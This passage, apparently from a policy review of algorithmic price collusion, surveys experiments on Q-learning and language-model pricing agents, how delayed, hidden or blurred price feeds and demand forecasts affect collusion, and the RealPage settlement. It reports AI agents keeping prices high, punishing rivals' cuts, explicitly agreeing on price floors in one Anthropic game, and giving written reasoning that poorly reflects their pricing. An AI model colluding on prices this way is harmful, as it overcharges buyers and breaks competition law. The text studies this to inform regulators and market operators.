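When demand was steady, seeing only the price raised profit. The price still revealed the rival's output, and the programs had a much smaller table to fill, with 555 entries instead of 3,375. Random demand reduced the profit gain by about 13 points for programs that saw only the price and by about 4 for the others. Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference of about 9 points to poor monitoring. When demand varied more, between 250 and 350, they estimated the effect of poor monitoring at about 17 points, but the profit gain was still 72%.

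The programs remembered only one period, so they couldn't track how long a price war had lasted. They learned to increase output a lot after a very low price and a little after a slightly low one, so the price recovered gradually and each war ended. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, but they did not compute the most profitable long deviation. That test later cast doubt on whether the programs in their pricing experiment were punishing deviations.

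Noise that persists may hinder collusion less. When demand shocks tended to carry over from one period to the next, the profit gain was about 86%. An operator that blurs prices should therefore probably draw each error independently. But unlike random demand, blurred prices would not add noise to sellers' profits. A Q-learning program would still observe its own earnings accurately, so these results may overstate how much a blurred feed can hinder collusion.

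Noise may disrupt collusion more when only one seller can see through it. Calvano's setting hid demand from both producers. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), Q-learning sellers colluded when both could see changes in demand. When only one could, it lowered its price in busy periods, the other reacted as if the cut were cheating, and the resulting price wars led to low prices throughout.

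Program designers may be able to offset noise. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, found that random shocks to earnings made it harder for simple Q-learning programs to keep cooperating, especially when each program had its own shocks, because these disrupted the programs' ability to return to cooperation at the same time. But when each designer could bias their program towards certain actions, a bias towards cooperation was often in the designer's own interest, and it restored cooperation to about the level without shocks. An outsider might have trouble detecting such a bias.

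### Bidders in an electricity market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four power generators that bid repeatedly to supply a small network. Each generator's bidding program received data on its own output and profit and the price at every point in the network, but not on rivals' bids. The programs used neural networks instead of a Q-learning table. From 18 combinations of demand, costs and network limits, the researchers picked three that looked suspicious and suitable for testing.

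They then made one generator bid as profitably as it could in the short run. In two of the three cases, other generators lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and later gradually raised them again. So published prices alone may be enough for bidders to notice a deviation and respond. In the third case, no other generator responded, and the high prices more likely came from power lines too small to let cheaper electricity through.

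Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also retrained the programs with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. The apparent punishment disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall. An operator that prevented retaliation in such a market could still see high prices, because some generators have little competition at their location.

The experiment did not compare different disclosure rules. During training, the part of each program that evaluated its bids could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share. The programs used only their own data when bidding, but the extra information may have helped them learn to respond to each other.

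### Which combinations remain untested

| Change to what sellers see | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prices four periods old instead of one | Two Q-learning sellers | Profit about 5% lower in three of eight comparisons, with little change in the rest |
| Average price since the seller's own last change | Two Q-learning sellers | Little collusion if sellers move independently, strong collusion if they move together |
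| Price blurred by random demand | Two Q-learning producers | Profit gain 9 to 17 points lower |
| Delay combined with averaging or noise | No known test | Unknown |
| Random error added by the operator | No known test | Unknown |
| Averages across several sellers | No known test | Unknown |

No one seems to have tested delayed, averaged or deliberately blurred feeds with language-model agents either, or with buyers' agents that use the same feed to search for lower prices. The second gap matters more for posted prices, since the field studies suggest that buyers' responses can determine whether disclosure raises or lowers them. An obvious next experiment on delay would use two sellers of identical goods with a δ of 0.95 and a feed at least 14 periods late, the shortest delay at which the theory predicts that collusion should fail.

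## Whether language-model agents need to see rivals' prices to price high

Delaying or blurring prices can prevent collusion only among sellers that use the prices they see. A language-model agent might charge a high price without looking at its rivals' prices, and hiding those prices would then not lower its own.

Most of the evidence comes from the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used for their Q-learning sellers. Each product costs $1 to make (taking the game's unit of money as a dollar). The products differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rivals loses some customers but not all. With two sellers, the competitive benchmark is about $1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92.

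### Three causes of a high price

Agents might keep prices high by punishing a rival's price cut with one of their own, to make undercutting unprofitable. They might instead copy rivals, raising or lowering their price towards whatever price they see, without trying to deter anyone. Or they might apply a fixed markup, such as charging double their cost, whatever rivals do. Not everyone would call a fixed markup collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word for any price above the competitive level, but cites an argument by Hartline that some high prices reflect one seller's failure to compete.

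Punishment requires sellers to notice cheating. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, worked out how often they need to notice it. Let C be a seller's profit per period from colluding, D its profit from cheating once, N its profit from competing, and ρ the chance that its rival detects the cheating. If detection ends the collusion for good, sticking to the high price is worthwhile if

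δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

For two glove suppliers, D is nearly $20,000, C is $10,000 and N is zero, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The minimum δ is 0.5 if the rival notices every price cut, 0.67 if it notices half and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. With a δ of 0.95, collusion can last even if the rival notices just over 5% of cuts. If suppliers are patient and punish the cuts they notice, hiding prices should therefore prevent collusion only if it conceals almost all cuts.

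As in the glove market, a seller can detect a rival's price cut from a drop in its own sales. If both sellers in the pricing game charge $1.80 and one cuts its price by 10%, the other loses about 30% of its sales.

Copying leads to a different prediction. Suppose each of two agents sets its price at a weighted average of the price it would choose alone, *d*, and its rival's last price, with weight *m* on the rival. Their prices settle at a distance of

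p₁ − p₂ = (d₁ − d₂) × (1 − m) / (1 + m),

and their average stays at (d₁ + d₂)/2. If the agents would choose $1.60 and $2.00 alone and *m* is 0.8, they end up at about $1.78 and $1.82. Hiding the prices would send them back to $1.60 and $2.00, with the same average. Buyers would still gain in a market like the glove auction, where the lowest price takes the whole order. But if agents copy only price cuts, visible prices pull everyone down to the lowest, and hiding them could make buyers worse off.

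| Change to the market | Agents that punish | Agents that copy | Agents with a fixed markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide rivals' prices from every seller | Prices fall to the benchmark, unless sales reveal cuts | Prices spread out around the same average | No change |
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals cut, and the cut doesn't pay | Rivals follow | No response |
| Force one seller to raise its price | No punishment | Rivals follow | No response |
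| Show a price that isn't a rival's | No response | Sellers move towards it | No response |

An agent that copies its rival's prices out of habit can still deter price cuts, as a punishment would. If it matches every cut in the next period, the rival gains little by cutting. Hiding prices would then remove this deterrent, but prices would fall only if some seller noticed that cutting had become profitable.

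### Matching to the penny

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each agent sought its own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One had written in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

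Anthropic does not report a game without the board, so it is unclear whether the agents needed the board. It also does not report how far the matched prices were above wholesale, which matters because identical sellers that compete hard also end up at the same price.

Agents built on the same model might choose the same price without seeing each other's prices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a branch of a software project. In a writing workshop, several agents that were free to write about anything called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

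The same thing happens with prices. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers, each using a cheap model from a different company. In the first period, when the agents had no prices to look at, all 220 sellers using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite asked $3.00, and all 220 using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $2.50. Four copies of either model would therefore ask the same price in the first period of a market with no listings board.

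### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents play the pricing game for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The experiment covered 21 markets with each of two prompts, and prices exceeded the benchmark with both. Profits were close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated the importance of long-run profit, and lower when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor typically sells more.

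Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars kept prices up by rewinding the markets to early periods and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average, or roughly 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. This is good evidence that concern about price wars affects prices, but a single note had only a small effect. Hiding prices might not remove this concern, since an agent can try to avoid a price war that its rival would never start.

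Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they interpreted as consistent with punishment. A 10-cent cut by the rival was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period under the prompt that produced higher prices, and about a fifth of a cent under the other prompt. Both responses are weaker than that of a seller that cares only about today's profit. Such a seller would cut its price by about 3 to 4 cents, because its most profitable price falls when its rival's price does.

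Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, and the results make the punishment explanation look even weaker. The prompt stressing profit again produced higher prices, but this time agents responded less to their rivals with that prompt than with the other. If punishment were keeping prices up, agents should have responded more with the prompt that produced higher prices.

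Garra then tested three remedies, none of which hid information from the sellers. On a scale where 0 is the benchmark price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers with the profit prompt priced at 0.57 before any remedy. A warning in the prompt that the market was monitored reduced this to 0.24. A charge that grew with past overpricing reduced it to 0.08, even though the agents didn't know the formula. Adding a third seller that set prices at random around the old benchmark pushed the other two sellers' prices below the new benchmark. Each figure comes from only seven markets.

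Reading what the agents write won't reliably show why they price high. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared the written reasoning of nine models with statistical patterns in their prices. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative aims but described poorly which factors moved its prices. GPT-5 accurately described which rivals it was responding to in markets with three sellers, and still priced above the benchmark.

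### Forcing an agent to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether agents punish price cuts. They copied a running market, including every agent's history, notes and upcoming random draws, and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and the forced agent drops to $1.63. If its rival matches the cut, the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copied market but still charges $1.81 in the original. Since the markets are otherwise the same, the cut explains the difference.

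Two copies of a model running on OpenAI's servers gave the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, even without a forced cut. This imperfect match makes the estimates noisier but does not bias them.

Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment if it was larger than a seller maximising today's profit would make and if cheating was unprofitable. They also multiplied all money amounts by ten. A seller that understands its market should then charge ten times as much, so a change in its real price suggests that its pricing depends on the particular numbers used. The table gives their main pricing results, using a price index that is 0 at the benchmark and 1 at the monopoly price.

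| Agent | Price index | Rival's response to each $1 of forced cut | Did cheating pay? | Tran and Yu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.73 | $1.30 | No | Punishes |
| GPT-5.2, set up as in Fish and colleagues | 1.23 | $1.01 | Unclear | Punishes |
| gpt-oss-20b, set up as in Fish and colleagues | 0.13 | $0.23 | Unclear | Attached to particular numbers |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | $0.09 | Yes | Attached to particular numbers |
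| Qwen3-0.6B, no extra training | 13.12 | $0.00 | Yes | Attached to particular numbers |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.06 | $0.00 | Unclear | Fixed markup |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | $0.00 | Yes | Deterred, but doesn't punish |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that cheats | 1.16 | $1.00 | No | Punishes, in 4 of 9 training runs |

Of nine agents that relied on prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 retaliated against rivals. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, but its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, compared with at most 16% for the open-weight models.

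Hiding rivals' prices should do little for most of these models. But most of them are small, and several were pricing badly rather than colluding. Qwen3-8B charged more than a monopolist would and earned less than it would have by competing. GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the pricing test, looks more strategic, because it stopped matching price cuts in full when its instructions made only the current period matter. Stronger models have since appeared. One model is weak evidence, but it would be unwise to assume that better agents will ignore their rivals as the small ones did.

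The two trained agents with price indices near 1.17 show why price data can't settle whether an agent needs to see its rival's prices to price high. Both charge about twice their cost when paired with a copy of themselves, and they earn almost the same profit, but one ignores a rival's price cut while the other matches it in full. The agent that matches cuts also follows a price *rise*, which suggests that it has learned to copy and that the punishment is a side effect. The punishment is also weak, since a rival still profits from cuts of up to 5%. Hiding prices would remove the number this agent copies but wouldn't change the other agent's behaviour.

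Tran and Yu also added a "reference price" of $1.34 to the prompt. Of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, 12 adopted this price instead of the one they had learned. An operator that displays an average or suggested price may therefore influence what some agents charge, even if that price contains no information about rivals.

### When one seller can't see the other

Keppo and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of hiding prices. They used two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model as the sellers and ran ten markets for each condition. When both sellers saw each other's past prices, they charged about $1.80, 22% above the benchmark. When one seller saw only its own prices, sales and profits, the average price fell to about $1.58, 7% above the benchmark.

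This fits the theory of punishment, in which a seller that can't see price cuts can't reliably punish them, so its rival is free to cheat. In the market that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller that could see prices tried several times to lead them up, then undercut its rival and settled at $1.55.

The blind seller's behaviour is also consistent with a fixed markup. It set its price at $1.60 in round 2, citing a lack of data on its rival, and settled there. The price may have fallen only because $1.60 was the model's cautious guess.

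Keppo and colleagues didn't test a market in which neither seller could see the other's prices, the condition that matters most to an operator. If the original high price depended on punishment, both sellers in such a market should end up near the $1.47 benchmark. If each instead picks $1.60 and keeps it, the price would be 9% above the benchmark, slightly higher than when only one seller couldn't see its rival's prices.

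In Byrne and colleagues' study of petrol retailers, by contrast, preventing one seller from seeing its rivals' prices softened competition. A rival can exploit such a seller by undercutting it, as the DeepSeek agent did, or by raising its own price without fear that the seller will undercut it further.

A smaller test with GPT-5-mini, using five markets per condition, gave a weaker result. Prices were 57% above the benchmark when both sellers could see each other's prices and 42% above it when one could not. Both are above the monopoly price, which is about 31% over the benchmark. If both sellers charged the average price in each case, hiding the rival's prices from one seller would have *raised* their profits by about a third, because it brought prices closer to the monopoly level. Buyers still gained, but the test hardly shows hidden prices breaking up successful collusion.

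Keppo and colleagues also found that prices were 36% above the benchmark with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and concluded that collusion fails with five. However, they used the two-seller benchmark of $1.47 throughout, and the benchmark falls as sellers are added, to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against these, prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% too high. Markups were still lower with four or five sellers, but five sellers that could all see one another's prices did not fully compete.

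### When sellers use different models

Hiding prices may also affect different models differently. In Lee's markets, every seller saw all four prices for the last 20 periods. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. When all four sellers used the same model, profits went 79% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT-5 nano, prices drifted to an average of $2.62, above the monopoly price, and sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

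Visible prices mattered mostly at the start. During the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their prices after about half of new undercuts, which brought prices down from their high opening levels. After that, they rarely changed their prices. Gemini sellers cut after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers after 18%. They retaliated too rarely for punishment to be a convincing explanation for the high prices.

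Hiding prices from the start could therefore backfire with these models. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at their opening price of $3.00, which is worse for buyers than a monopoly price. In the other 16, sellers lowered their prices, probably in part because they could see and respond to each other's cuts. Hiding prices after period 30 might change very little.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 92% on the profit scale, more than either model did alone. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 73%, compared with an average of 48% for the two models separately. But Claude and DeepSeek together reached 33%, compared with 52%, and a market with one seller of each model reached 2%, compared with 40%. Lee ran 20 markets of each kind, and in the main test none of these differences remained significant after correcting for the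 number of comparisons. The fall in the fully mixed market passed a second test.

The most plausible explanation is that Gemini opens high and stops lowering its price early, so other sellers can settle just below it. In markets with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers averaged $1.85 and DeepSeek sellers $1.79. Undercutting Gemini gave DeepSeek noticeably higher profits, and Gemini seldom responded. An investigator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore find one that followed the high price instead of the one that set it.

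Greater differences between sellers' pricing agents had a clearer effect in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. Prices were only 2% to 8% above the benchmark when their DeepSeek agent was paired with a Q-learning program, compared with 21% when it was paired with a smaller version of the same model. The 21% figure was about the same as with two identical agents. An operator may therefore learn more about the risk of collusion by asking what kind of pricing agent each seller uses than by counting the brands of language model.

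### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that sellers who are good at maximising profit can keep prices high without threatening to punish cuts, contrary to what economists have usually assumed. One seller in the paper's model uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed probability distribution and never reacts to anything.

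The glove market shows how this can work. Supplier B draws its price so that the chance of its being above any price *p* is 0.74/(*p* − 4), for prices from $4.74 up to $6. On the remaining 37% of days it asks $6. Supplier A, the learner, compares its options:

- Asking $5 earns $1 a box and wins 74% of the time, for an average of 74 cents.
- Asking $5.50 earns $1.50 and wins 49% of the time, again for about 74 cents.
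- Asking just under $6 earns nearly $2 and wins 37% of the time, for about 74 cents once more.

A gains nothing by undercutting, and B can adjust the odds slightly so that just under $6 is A's best price. B then wins on the other 63% of days at lower prices. Each supplier earns about $7,400 a day and the hospitals pay about $5.47 a box, although neither has threatened the other. B can't take the whole market by always asking $5.98, because A would learn to undercut it.

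In this example, the suppliers together earn 74% of the monopoly profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues could prove only a much smaller share in general, but their numerical results suggest that about 74% is achievable. They also show that two learners of several common types drive prices down in a simple market, which agrees with Nisan and Zerah's result.

Hiding prices would probably not prevent this arrangement, because B ignores A's prices and A could manage without seeing B's. A uses B's prices to work out what other prices would have earned, but it could estimate this more slowly from its own sales, as the Exp3 bidders did. It isn't clear how often real agents would price this way, since B's prices have to vary in roughly the right way.

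Hiding prices can even *cause* high prices when sellers are still learning about demand. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate how their own price affects their sales. In one of their simulated markets, a seller's average sales are

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

The competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. Suppose each seller ignores the other's price, and their prices happen to rise and fall together. When a seller raises its price by 1, its sales drop by only 0.6, because its rival's price has risen too. The seller therefore underestimates how much buyers care about price. The price that looks best to it is 2.5/(2 × 0.6), or 2.08, which is the collusive price.

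Wu and Zeevi's sellers experiment independently, so their prices don't move perfectly together. If they experiment enough over time, prices reach the competitive level. If experimentation fades too quickly, prices can settle at many levels, some close to collusive. Sellers that take account of rivals' prices learn the true demand, and the market becomes competitive. So showing sellers their rivals' prices can help them compete, as showing the minimum bid to win did in some auctions. But these sellers care only about current revenue, so they have no reason to use the prices to punish rivals.

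Agents built on the same model may be especially prone to this mistake if they tend to experiment at the same time. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Hansen and co-authors on an extreme case, in which two identical programs with no randomness always test the same price at the same time, so their tests never show what either would gain by undercutting the other.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

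No published experiment seems to have hidden rivals' prices from every language-model seller in a market and then forced one of them to cheat. Doing both would separate the three causes, using four conditions:

- All sellers see all prices throughout.
- No seller ever sees a rival's price.
- All sellers see prices for the first 100 periods and none afterwards.
- All sellers see a price feed recorded in a different market, labelled as their rivals' prices.

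Hiding rivals' prices halfway through would show whether sellers need to see them to keep prices high or only to reach a high price. The recorded feed would identify copying, because agents that copy would drift towards its prices, which are unrelated to their own market. The researchers should also duplicate each market at several points and force one seller to cut its price in one duplicate and raise it in another.

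Demand in the experiment must vary at random. Otherwise, sellers could detect a rival's 10% price cut from the 30% drop in their own sales, even with prices hidden. Typical swings in sales should be at least that large, and the agents should have time before the test to learn how much sales normally vary.

The experiment should use current frontier models, with markets of two and five sellers and with both identical and mixed models. That makes 16 combinations. Each needs about 26 markets for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.3 on the profit scale, judging by how much Lee's all-Gemini markets varied. At 200 periods per market, the experiment would need about 291,000 model calls, excluding those for the forced cuts and rises, compared with 176,000 in Lee's experiment. Each call would also cost more with frontier models.

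## Demand forecasts and data pooled by a third party

Some marketplaces publish demand figures, and some sellers get them from an outside firm that pools data from competitors. These figures help a cartel charge more when demand is high and tell whether a drop in sales came from weak demand or from a member undercutting the others. They can also undermine the cartel by helping each member see when to cheat.

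### Why booms are hard for cartels

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner argued that cheating on a cartel is most profitable when demand is high. A seller that undercuts its rivals in a boom wins an unusually large order, but they punish it later, when demand may be back to normal. A cartel may therefore have to charge less in a boom to keep its members from cheating.

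In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) model two sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to make. The seller with the lower price gets every sale, and the number of units sold is the demand level minus that price. In each period, the demand level is 10 or 6 with equal probability. The sellers know the current level only if a third party discloses it.

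If the third party discloses demand, a patient cartel charges 5 in busy periods and 3 in slow ones. It earns 25 and 9, or 17 on average. If the third party hides demand, the cartel has to charge the same price in both, and its best choice is 4. It then earns 24 in busy periods and 8 in slow ones, or 16 on average. Knowing demand therefore adds only about 6% to a patient cartel's profit.

Now suppose that δ is 0.52. In a busy period, a seller that undercuts the price of 5 earns nearly 25 instead of 12.5. It cheats because this gain of nearly 12.5 exceeds the value of the future collusive profit it loses, which averages 8.5 per period and is worth 8.5 × 0.52/0.48, or about 9.2, today. The cartel can reduce the temptation by charging less in busy periods, but this also reduces the future profit that a cheat would lose, so the price has to fall further still. The most profitable prices the cartel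 can sustain are about 1.21 in busy periods and 3 in slow ones, which reduce its combined profit to an average of 9.8 per period.

Hiding demand from sellers lets this cartel hold its price of 4. A seller that can't tell a busy period from a slow one expects to gain 8 by undercutting that price and to lose 8 × 0.52/0.48, or about 8.7, so it keeps to the price and the cartel earns 16.

The effect on buyers is just as uneven. Buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they actually pay. It averages 10 per period with either cartel if the sellers don't know demand. If they do, it rises to about 21.6 with the impatient cartel and falls to 8.5 with the patient one.

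On this theory, an operator should disclose demand to impatient sellers and hide it from patient ones. But disclosure hurts the cartel only if the discount factor δ is between 0.5 and 0.59, or between 0.80 and 0.85 with five sellers. Suppliers that meet every day are normally more patient than that. The argument also assumes that booms don't last. If one busy period usually leads to another, a seller that cheats during a boom has more future profit to lose.

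### The forecast a cartel would choose

A cartel that could design its own demand forecast would want partial disclosure. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that the most profitable design for markets like this one, where sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, is called upper censorship. The third party reports demand accurately when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reports only that it is above the cutoff.

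Suppose the hospitals' daily glove orders ranged from 5,000 to 15,000 boxes. Under upper censorship, the suppliers might get an exact forecast on any day below 11,000 boxes and only the word "busy" on any other day. The cartel can adjust its price to the forecast on slow days, when cheating earns little. On a "busy" day, suppliers can't tell whether orders have reached 15,000 boxes, the level at which cheating would be most profitable. The cartel's ideal cutoff is the highest one at which no supplier wants to cheat on a "busy" day.

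Wang and Ye's example has only two demand levels, so the third party has to mislabel some slow periods as busy. At a δ of 0.52, the best rule for the cartel labels about 32% of slow periods correctly and the rest as busy. The expected demand level after a busy label is then about 8.4, and the cartel charges 4.2. The table gives the cartel's average profit, calculated from Wang and Ye's formulas.

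| Discount factor | Demand disclosed | Demand hidden | Upper censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 9.8 | 16 | 16.2 |
| 0.58 | 14.5 | 16 | 16.8 |
| 0.60 or more | 17 | 16 | 17 (by disclosing everything) |

At 0.52, upper censorship hardly improves on hiding demand, so the cartel's main gain comes from not knowing when the booms are. An operator could still adopt upper censorship by accident, because a demand gauge that shows exact numbers up to a point and "high" beyond it looks like a harmless simplification. The same reasoning suggests that a cartel would dislike the reverse, with exact numbers on busy days and one label for all slow ones, but Wang and Ye did not test this.

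### Programs that learn with and without forecasts

Wang and Ye then replaced the theoretical sellers with two Q-learning programs, each choosing among 11 prices from 0 to 5. Each program based its price on both sellers' last prices and, if the third party disclosed demand, on the demand levels in the last and current periods. Wang and Ye tried 50 discount factors from 0.50 to 0.99 and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

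The programs earned more under full disclosure of demand than under no disclosure when discount factors were low, and less when they were high, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. The same reversal appeared with the differentiated products of Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. As theory predicts, the programs earned more under upper censorship than under full disclosure at every discount factor, although this compares the best of nine versions of upper censorship with a single version of full disclosure.

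Theory recommends that an operator with patient bidders hide demand from them, but the simulation suggests that doing so would raise the bidders' profits. Wang and Ye plot the profits but don't state the size of the gap, so it is hard to judge how much an operator should worry.

They also don't establish why the ranking reverses. The programs may learn to collude more easily when they have fewer situations to distinguish. Each program's table has 121 rows without demand data, one for each pair of past prices, and 484 with it. Calvano and colleagues' simulated producers also colluded more with a smaller table when demand was steady. Giving the programs a random signal unrelated to demand would test this explanation, because it would enlarge the table without informing them. If profits at high discount factors fell just as much, the information in the demand data would not be the cause.

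Wang and Ye's experiment is too narrow to support their conclusion that limits on sharing competitors' non-public data may backfire. Both programs received the rival's last price in every treatment, so a price cut was never secret. The treatments differed only in the programs' information about demand. The result is therefore no reason to show sellers their rivals' prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, a 2024 paper, similarly warns that restricting data can promote collusion between programs that learn by trial and error, but it concerns consumer data.

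When sellers can't see rivals' prices, the effect of demand data also depends on when it is released. A forecast released before bidding helps a cartel member choose which day to cheat, and helps the cartel set its price. A report released after bidding comes too late for either, but it helps the cartel work out whether a member cheated. An operator that hides prices should therefore be especially reluctant to publish exact demand figures after each auction.

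### Is the shared data to blame?

The best-known dispute over pooled data concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to US landlords. The software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes the alleged arrangement as hub-and-spoke collusion, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a central company (the hub) rather than directly.

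The economist Joseph Harrington argues that restricting data is the wrong response. According to Wang and Ye's summary, his article *A Critique of Recent Remedies for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms* (2025) argues that the shared data does not cause the harm. In related work, he focuses on competitors' agreement to adopt the same pricing program. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) cites his view that a third party breaks existing law if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm known to produce prices above the competitive level.

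In the glove market, a ban on pooling suppliers' data could allow harmful advice and block advice that helps suppliers compete. If the hospitals' $6 limit is public, a software company could advise all five suppliers to ask $6 without using any confidential data, so the ban would not stop it. The ban would stop a company that pooled the suppliers' order histories to forecast demand, then advised each supplier on how to win business from the others.

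Pooled data can still make collusion easier. If the operator hides bids, a company that collects them from all five suppliers can give the suppliers a way to monitor one another. Evidence from housing fits both better forecasting and collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts, as better forecasting would lead them to do. They also found that rents were higher where more landlords used the software, which is harder to explain by better forecasting alone.

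Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) raise a broader objection in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They prove that, in some games, agents that learn well from their own results inevitably generate useful information about each other. Information is useful in their sense if an agent earns more by varying its actions than it could have earned from any fixed action.

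Their proof starts from an agent with three options. Suppose it plays for 1,000 rounds, and its opponent's behaviour changes after the first 500:

| Option | Payoff per round, first half | Payoff per round, second half | Total if played throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −250 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good learner plays option 1 throughout the first half and earns 250. In the second half, it can stay with option 1 for at most 250 rounds. If it stayed longer, it would have done better by playing option 3 whenever it chose option 1, and a good learner avoids that mistake. It spends the other rounds on option 2. Its total is at least 250, while no fixed option earns more than zero. The agent's switch to option 2 now reveals that the opponent has changed. In the full proof, the opponent is another learning agent that gradually changes its own behaviour.

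Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators can't ban all implicit exchange of information without also banning the kind of learning that finds competitive prices, though they acknowledge that their example is a worst case. The conclusion seems right, but few regulators have tried to impose such a ban. Hartline and colleagues describe a bill before the US Senate as banning all communication channels between algorithms. The version quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) prohibits pricing algorithms that use, or were trained on, "nonpublic competitor data", so an agent could still learn from its own sales and from posted prices. Hartline and colleagues favour closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, which is roughly what the RealPage settlement provides.

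### What RealPage may use

The US government sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal court approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The main limits in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) are these:

- **Recommending rents.** The software may not use competing landlords' non-public data. There are narrow exceptions, such as for a new building with no history, which may borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
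- **Training the software.** RealPage may use competitors' non-public data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Its three existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- **Showing data to landlords.** RealPage's pricing software may not show one landlord another's non-public data "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", apart from some survey data collected before October 2024.
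- **Nudging rents upwards.** If the software limits how far a recommended rent can rise or fall in a day, the limits must be equal in both directions. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

The restrictions cover data on demand as well as prices. The number of visitors and applications a building receives counts as non-public data if the public can't readily get those figures. RealPage's software can still learn from old data how renters tend to respond to a higher rent, but it can't use competitors' confidential records to detect that demand in Raleigh is strong this week.

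Public data remains available, including asking rents and anything a landlord would tell someone who plausibly claims to be looking for an apartment. The antitrust lawyer Lee Hepner objected, in remarks reported by Common Dreams, that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". He is right that public data can be enough for a cartel, but the settlement limits one company's conduct for up to seven years and doesn't legalise agreements to fix prices. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Justice Department explains that the right limits on data depend on the industry and the facts, so an operator can't treat the settlement's limits as a general standard.

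Later settlements with landlords differ in ways that matter to an operator. Terms proposed in September 2026 would bar Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, from using an outside company's pricing algorithm trained on other landlords' data, however old the data is, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). They would also bar outside software that pools data from the different owners whose buildings Pinnacle manages. The terms the Justice Department (2026) proposed in July for another landlord, Willow Bridge, specify that a paid subscription does not by itself make data non-public.

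Several states told the court that the federal settlement does not resolve their own claims, and in October 2026 another federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

### Rules beyond the settlement

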